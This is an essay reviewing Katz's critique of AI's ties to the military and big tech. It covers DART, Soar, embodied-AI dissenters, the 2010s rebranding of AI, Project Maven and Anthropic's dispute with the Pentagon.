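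Katz also quotes Hans Moravec, who claimed an even wider range of successes for AI. Moravec told the historian Daniel Crevier that e-mail, which helped coordinate the troops, had grown out of AI. He also said that loading a transport plane was a problem of dynamic programming, a mathematical method for breaking a large decision into smaller ones, and that people had once considered it AI. Katz concludes that AI "is that which can serve the American war machine". Katz has a point about e-mail, since a tool does not become AI just because AI researchers helped invent it.

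Roland and Shiman, by contrast, place DART among the planning applications that progress in expert systems made possible. They mention this only briefly and say little about how DART's makers built it, but their description fits the rest of the programme. The Navy's battle-management software included an expert system called FRESH, which tracked the readiness of ships in the Pacific and helped assign them to tasks. By 1987 it could do in ninety minutes work that took the staff fifteen hours. Planning had also been a central problem of AI since the General Problem Solver. If DART used these established methods, its makers had an ordinary technical reason for calling it AI, which would have applied equally to a civilian scheduling program.

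Katz's rule also predicts too much. The Gulf War depended on many computer systems that nobody called AI, and DARPA could promote neural networks to the military without calling them AI. His examples support a narrower claim, that people in the field took as much credit as they could after a victory.

### Soar and the simulated pilot

Soar is a better example of military needs changing what researchers built. Allen Newell and his colleagues started it in the 1980s to create a "cognitive architecture", a single framework for all the abilities that researchers usually study separately, such as vision, language and planning. Newell had come to think that studying one task at a time would never produce a theory of the whole mind. Soar's original name, State, Operator and Result, recalls the General Problem Solver.

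In the 1990s Soar's developers built TacAir-Soar, a version for the Air Force that flew simulated aircraft in training exercises. One exercise ran on more than 300 computers at six sites, with up to 3,700 computer-generated vehicles on a detailed model of the terrain. Soar controlled all the American fixed-wing planes, as many as a hundred at once. Serving officers watched and gave orders in real time. The developers wrote that all the task requirements came from existing military needs, and that they could not simplify the problem to suit themselves.

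Katz argues that simulating battlefields changed the theory behind Soar. The General Problem Solver had been abstract, but a convincing battlefield required detail, so Soar had to mix in methods that Newell and Simon would have kept out. He concludes that Soar's makers took the military's aims as a blueprint for the human mind.

The first part is persuasive, because a customer set the task and the system grew to meet it. The conclusion goes further than the evidence, because Newell's ambition to model a complete mind came before the Air Force job and did not depend on it. Katz also emphasizes the phrase "killer application", which he takes almost literally. The phrase comes from a 2001 article in which John Laird and Michael van Lent recommended interactive computer games as a place to pursue human-level AI. Games and military simulators need many of the same things, so the developers could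 move between them, but this also means the simulated soldier was only one of the uses they had in mind.

### The dissenters

In his sixth chapter, Katz looks at researchers who tried an alternative to AI's picture of the mind as a detached calculator. They emphasised bodies, surroundings and practical skill, and several also hoped for a gentler science. He argues that the military absorbed their ideas too, which suggests that AI's military ties didn't come only from its picture of the mind.

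Hubert Dreyfus, the philosopher who had compared AI to alchemy, argued that no list of rules could capture something as simple as a chair. He thought people understand chairs because they get tired, their knees bend the way they do, and they live among tables and desks. In the 1970s and 1980s the Air Force paid Dreyfus and his brother Stuart to apply this thinking to pilots. They recommended training that engaged a pilot's imagination in a realistic situation, with time in a cockpit, over passive listening to an instructor.

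Philip Agre, a researcher at MIT's AI laboratory, recounted keeping a diary of washing dishes and cooking, and noticing how little these activities resembled the planning in AI programs. People mostly responded to what was in front of them. He decided to build a robot that made breakfast, but describing even the hands that would do the work led him into endless anatomy and physics. Whenever he simplified enough to make progress, he brought back the assumptions he was trying to escape.

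Agre's ideas were more successful than his robot. One of his papers became widely cited, which he attributed partly to luck, because his models of improvised activity appeared just as the military was turning towards autonomous battlefield robots under Strategic Computing. DARPA and the AI community soon agreed that "autonomous agents" and "reactive planning" were important, with what he called "scant and mostly disruptive participation from us". Whenever he offered a program built on different assumptions about knowledge, colleagues and officials treated it as another useful technique.

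Rodney Brooks, also at MIT, built robots without a central model of the world. Each robot had layers of simple behaviours that reacted to its surroundings, and useful behaviour emerged from the interaction of these layers. Francisco Varela, Evan Thompson and Eleanor Rosch praised this work in *The Embodied Mind* (1991), which drew on Buddhism and called for concern for others. In 1989, Brooks had sat on a DARPA panel that reviewed a battlefield simulator, and had calculated that the whole Army could fight in it at once for well under $20 billion. His company iRobot later sold the Roomba vacuum cleaner and the PackBot, which American forces used in Iraq and Afghanistan.

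Some officers adopted the philosophy as well as the machines. Paul Van Riper, a retired Marine general, argued that nobody could plan a war from the centre, and cited the free-market economist Friedrich Hayek in support. The analyst Andrew Ilachinski simulated battles in which each soldier followed a few local rules and the movement of the whole force emerged from them. An institute created by the Army at the University of Southern California trained soldiers in rooms built to resemble Iraqi homes, with virtual people on screens. Researchers have combined Soar with simulations of this kind, using its older symbolic reasoning to drive characters with lifelike gestures and cultural traits. In one scenario, the designers could make a police officer Iraqi or German, Sunni or Shia, introverted or extroverted.

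Some dissenters ended up working for the Pentagon, but Terry Winograd of Stanford refused military money. With Fernando Flores, a former minister in Salvador Allende's government in Chile, he wrote a critique of AI that proposed building computers to help people act together. Their example, a program called The Coordinator, organised requests and promises at work. Lucy Suchman objected that it let managers assign and monitor tasks but gave employees no such power over managers. Katz treats this as the same failure, with business rather than the military as the patron, and concludes that a new theory of mind is not enough without new institutions.

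The chapter is convincing on that point, but it undermines Katz's earlier argument that AI's models of thought reflected the military world in which researchers worked, with its central command and clear objectives. The military was equally willing to use models with no central command. If officers could find a use for Newell's planner, Agre's improvising cook and Brooks's robots, the military's needs do not explain why researchers believed in any one of them.

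## Was AI rebranded in the 2010s to serve surveillance, business and war?

By the start of the 2000s, "artificial intelligence" had gone out of fashion. The historian Philip Mirowski wrote in 2002 that AI had "lost the knack of blinding people with science, at least for now". Fifteen years later, newspapers, governments and banks were talking about it. Katz thinks the term came back because large technology companies wanted a new name for collecting and analysing data on a vast scale. He first made this argument in a preprint, *Manufacturing an Artificial Intelligence Revolution* (2017), and expanded it in the book.

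### Old work under a new name

For the preprint, Katz counted how often "big data" and "artificial intelligence" appeared in news and other publications from 1980 to 2016, using the Factiva database. Mentions of AI began to climb in the late 2000s and rose fastest in 2013, after "big data" had become popular. He also searched the papers of NIPS (now NeurIPS), a machine-learning conference that Google and Facebook helped fund. The share containing "artificial intelligence" roughly doubled between 2005 and 2015.

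These counts show that more people were using the term, but not that it was replacing another. Katz does not report a fall in the use of "big data", and a NIPS paper counted even if it mentioned AI only in passing.

Katz also lists eleven academics whom companies recruited to head AI laboratories, including Geoffrey Hinton, who went from the University of Toronto to Google, and Yann LeCun, who went from New York University to Facebook. He says many such recruits would not previously have called themselves AI researchers. That describes Hinton and LeCun poorly, since they had spent their careers on neural networks, which were the leading example of AI by the early 1990s. It fits statisticians better. Michael Jordan, who works in both statistics and computer science, said that people in his line of work "find themselves suddenly called AI researchers".

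Katz's more convincing examples have little to do with neural networks. The Global Big Data Conference, founded in 2013, became the Global Artificial Intelligence Conference within a few years. In 2018 Google renamed its whole research division from Google Research to Google AI, while making clear that its work would go on as usual. That year the *Harvard Business Review* presented a study of facial colour and emotion as AI, though the study never used the term and relied on a statistical technique from the early twentieth century.

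Google did change what people called AI, since it was renaming work it paid for. But a simpler explanation than a campaign is that neural networks began to work well, the term AI gained prestige, and people doing other things borrowed it. Katz dismisses the technical explanation as recycled, quoting Seymour Papert of MIT, who in 1988 mocked a "purely technical account" of an earlier revival of neural networks. But Papert granted that faster computers had helped, and wanted a social explanation as well.

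Katz describes what companies gained with a phrase from the legal scholar Alain Supiot, "governance by the numbers", which means turning an activity into measurements and then steering people by ranking them. The AI systems of the 2010s needed a number to maximise, so every new use gave companies a reason to measure something else. For software to guide scientists, for instance, someone must define good science numerically, and Google already collected citation counts through Google Scholar.

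Katz adds that writers on AI used it to recommend familiar economic policies. In *Humans Need Not Apply* (2015), Jerry Kaplan proposed corporate tax cuts and a restructured Social Security system in response to the prospect of lost jobs. In 1986 Nils Nilsson had warned that high taxes on automation would destroy the incentive to automate. The two arguments are similar, but a writer who dislikes redistribution could make them about any labour-saving machine.

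### The Snowden leaks

In 2013 Edward Snowden leaked documents about mass surveillance by America's National Security Agency, including its access to data held by Google, Microsoft and Facebook. Katz argues that "big data" then began to sound like spying, while "AI" suggested clever machines, so the new term drew attention away from surveillance. His example is a January 2014 *New York Times* report on Google's purchase of the start-up DeepMind. The report did not connect AI with surveillance or the Pentagon, and it ended with a cofounder's warning about superintelligent machines.

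The order of events is evidence against a strong version of this argument. Google started a neural-network project with Andrew Ng of Stanford in 2011. In autumn 2012 a network from Hinton's group in Toronto won the leading image-recognition contest by a wide margin, and Google bought Hinton's small company in March 2013. The Snowden stories began that June. By Katz's own counts, mentions of AI were already rising in the late 2000s. Some of the publicity did come after the leaks, when Facebook hired LeCun in December 2013 and Google bought DeepMind a month later. The leaks may therefore have influenced how companies talked about neural networks, but they do not explain why companies adopted them.

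Katz mostly makes a weaker claim, about the effects of the rebranding. He told DigiLabour that the turn to AI "temporarily distracted" people from a critical view of big data, which could be true even if nobody intended it. But in the preprint he also writes of a "rebranding campaign", which implies a plan, and he cites no internal document or witness to show that any company had one.

The claim about effects is weak too. One article that leaves out surveillance can't show that readers forgot about it, and public anger at technology companies grew as AI became fashionable. Green (2021), in *Technology Ethics in Action*, lists some of the reasons for this anger. In 2018 the press revealed that the firm Cambridge Analytica had harvested Facebook users' data for political advertising, and that Google was helping the Pentagon analyse drone footage. Oxford Dictionaries made "techlash" one of its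 words of the year. Katz himself says that the separation of AI from surveillance "could not last long".

Katz also accuses new institutes for AI ethics and bias of making old projects look progressive. Microsoft backed the AI Now Institute at New York University, whose two founders worked for Microsoft and Google. MIT's Schwarzman College of Computing took $350 million from Stephen Schwarzman, who spoke of "ethical AI" while his investment company, Blackstone, was evicting tenants in several countries. The evictions are a fair reason to criticise MIT's choice of donor, but they are little evidence about the research. When he wrote the preprint, Katz was himself affiliated with one of the institutes he criticises, Harvard's Berkman Klein Center. Green, a member of a working group there, offers a partial answer. He agrees that companies use talk of ethics to deflect criticism and regulation,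 which he calls "ethics-washing", but he thinks the real dispute is over who gets to define ethics. On that view, critics who walk away leave the companies to define it.

### China, drones and Kissinger

In the summer of 2017 the Chinese government published a plan to build AI into its military and civilian affairs. Katz describes panic in Washington. A *Washington Post* columnist called for a "Sputnik moment", and by 2018 the Pentagon had committed two billion dollars to AI. *MIT Technology Review* warned that new Chinese chips could threaten American security, much as promoters had warned about Japanese machines in the 1980s.

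The language fits Katz's pattern well, but he exaggerates what the plan caused. He says the plan led American officials to consider limiting Chinese involvement in American companies. The Reuters report he cites is from June 2017, a month before the plan came out. The Pentagon had already approved its best-known AI project that April.

Weapons makers also took up the term. A representative of Israel Aerospace Industries said in 2018 that AI was "at the heart of our operations" and would be in most of the company's systems within two years. Katz argues that outsiders usually can't tell how automated such weapons are, and that it makes no difference because the label helps to sell them anyway. But how automated a weapon is matters a great deal to anyone deciding who is responsible when a drone kills the wrong person.

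Katz also discusses Henry Kissinger, the former secretary of state, who at 95 wrote an essay for the *Atlantic* calling for a "major national project" on AI. Kissinger had been struck by AlphaGo, a DeepMind program that beat champions at the board game Go, and wondered whether humanity might meet the same fate as the Incas did when the Spanish arrived. The historian Greg Grandin has described Kissinger as a man who exercised power for its own sake, and Katz suggests that Kissinger recognised his own politics in a machine that wins without any notion of meaning. This reading of Kissinger is clever, but it does not explain why the Pentagon bought AI software.

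### Project Maven

In April 2017 the Pentagon approved Project Maven, which used AI to find people, vehicles and other objects in drone video. *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026), a review of the journalist Katrina Manson's history of Maven, reports that special forces in Somalia at first found the software useless and disconnected it. They later discovered that it could sometimes help, and during one raid an algorithm detected someone in the bushes whom all the human screeners had missed. Even so, more than half its detections were wrong.

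Google's employees protested when they learned in 2018 that the company was involved in Project Maven. Google decided not to renew its contract and promised not to use AI for weapons or surveillance. The Maven team kept using its algorithms after the contract ended in 2019, and Google dropped the promise less than seven years after making it.

Maven proved useful in the war in Ukraine. From 2022 an American army corps used it to send the Ukrainians the locations of possible targets, as many as 267 in one day. By then the data-analysis company Palantir had built a platform for it, the Maven Smart System. In 2024 Palantir won a five-year contract to extend the platform to thousands of users at five military commands, as Albon (2024) reported in *Palantir wins contract to expand access to Project Maven AI tools*.

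The Maven Smart System had about 50,000 users in January 2026 and more than 100,000 by September, after the war with Iran began, according to Harper (2026) in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief AI officer, said it had helped American forces strike 13,000 targets in 38 days. Like the officials who praised DART after the Gulf War, he did not say how many they would have hit without it. But the military plainly relies on Maven, which has replaced "six, eight, ten" older systems for analysing data, as Croxton (2026) reports in *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app*.

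Maven supports Katz's claim about relabelling in a way he could not have known. In 2011, years before Maven, American forces in Afghanistan were using Palantir's software to combine fingerprints, weather patterns and other data on roadside bombs. Palantir's platform for combining data is now the military's most prominent AI system, and Stanley praised it as both "data-centric warfare" and "AI at scale". Some of what the Pentagon buys as AI is still big data. However, the failure in Somalia is evidence against Katz's view that the label matters more than the machine, because special forces had no use for a tool called AI until it found things.

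### Refusing the Pentagon's terms

The leading AI companies now also sell directly to the Pentagon. In July 2025 it announced contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. Anthropic later resisted pressure to widen the permitted uses of its Claude models. The Pentagon wanted them for autonomous weapons and surveillance, according to TechRadar's *'Illegal and baseless'*. The Pentagon designated Anthropic a "supply chain risk", a label officials more often give to companies they suspect of ties to hostile governments, as Croxton (2026) notes in *Anthropic loses legal fight to shed DOD's designation as a 'supply-chain risk'*.

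In August 2026 Judge Rita Lin, in California, ruled for Anthropic. Popular AI (2026) explains in *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude* that, under her ruling, the Pentagon may drop a supplier whose terms it dislikes but may not punish the supplier by ordering other agencies to cut ties, or by forbidding military contractors to do unrelated business with it. A month later the federal appeals court in Washington found "ample support" for labeling Anthropic a supply chain risk, with one judge dissenting, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*.

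Much of this fits Katz's account. Anthropic had accepted military work and was disputing its terms, and when it held out, other companies, including Google, were more willing to agree. The government also showed what it could do to a company that refused. But Katz's account explains the Pentagon's behaviour better than Anthropic's. In 1975 SRI drew up a table of military tasks to please DARPA because it needed the money, whereas Anthropic could refuse its military customer and keep releasing leading models. Katz might answer that Anthropic was serving capital instead of empire, since his thesis names both. But if the two patrons can fight each other in court, knowing that AI serves the powerful is not enough to predict what a company will do.

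Companies can risk such quarrels because they have so much private money. The Pentagon invested $7.4 billion in AI in 2017, according to Green. Its latest budget request, Kraus reports, includes $58.5 billion for AI-enabled command and control and $54 billion for autonomous and remotely operated systems. That is a huge increase, though Congress could refuse it and much of it would buy equipment. Amazon, Microsoft, Meta and Alphabet, Google's parent company, together spent well over $300 billion on capital projects in 2025, much of it on data centres for AI. The comparison is rough because some of that money paid for other things, such as Amazon's warehouses.

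The Pentagon paid for the laboratories in the 1960s, but it is now short of computing power, which the companies have in abundance. James Mazol, a senior Pentagon official, said at a conference Harper covered that this was one of the Pentagon's biggest challenges, because it cannot train models on classified data in commercial data centres.

### What the systems can do

In 2017 Katz was confident that the systems companies called AI "aren't in danger of approaching human thought". He took photographs whose meaning depends on history and used them to test Show and Tell, a Google neural network that had learned to caption pictures from hundreds of thousands of examples. In one, a Palestinian man at a checkpoint lifts his shirt to show an Israeli soldier that he is unarmed. The program captioned it "a group of people standing on top of a snow covered slope". Another shows Ruby Bridges, a six-year-old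 black girl, going to a newly desegregated school in 1960 with federal marshals. The program captioned it "a group of men standing next to each other".

Katz published seven such captions and chose the pictures to make his point, so his test can't show how often the programs made mistakes. It did show a gap between what these programs could do and what their promoters said they could do. He also cited cognitive scientists who found that DeepMind's program for playing Atari games needed about 38 days' worth of practice, and that changing the colours on the screen would ruin its performance unless someone retrained it.

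Katz mistakenly treated these failures as lasting. He wrote that more training on labelled images would not prepare a system for the Ruby Bridges photograph, and later that computing systems leave out historical context "by design". He was right that captions alone would not supply that context, but current models learn from enormous amounts of text as well as pictures, and they can explain photographs like these, including the history behind them.

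AI has since advanced quickly in mathematics. In July 2024 two Google DeepMind systems, AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2, solved four of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school-age mathematicians, which was enough for a silver medal. AlphaProof solved three of the four, writing its proofs in Lean, a formal language that lets a computer check every step. A year later systems from Google DeepMind and OpenAI each solved five of the six new problems, enough for gold, and wrote their proofs in ordinary English. People already knew the answers to these problems, but the systems had to find the proofs themselves.

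Several of Katz's arguments depend on his low opinion of the technology's abilities. He called the AI revolution "manufactured" partly because he thought companies had created a false impression of what their systems could do. He treated forecasts of lost jobs mainly as a pretext for policies that favour business. Now that AI systems can do so much more, those forecasts deserve to be taken seriously, even if the policies are as self-serving as he says.

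Katz's evidence on relabelling and funding, such as Google renaming its research division and Schwarzman paying for the college named after him, does not depend on what any program could do. Neither does his argument that people and institutions, rather than algorithms, put others in prison. That argument applies equally to choosing targets in war.

Katz's concern about war is stronger now that the systems work. One officer told Manson about agreeing with Maven's conclusions in quick succession: "Accept. Accept. Accept." The special forces in Somalia had seen Maven fail too often to accept its conclusions that quickly.
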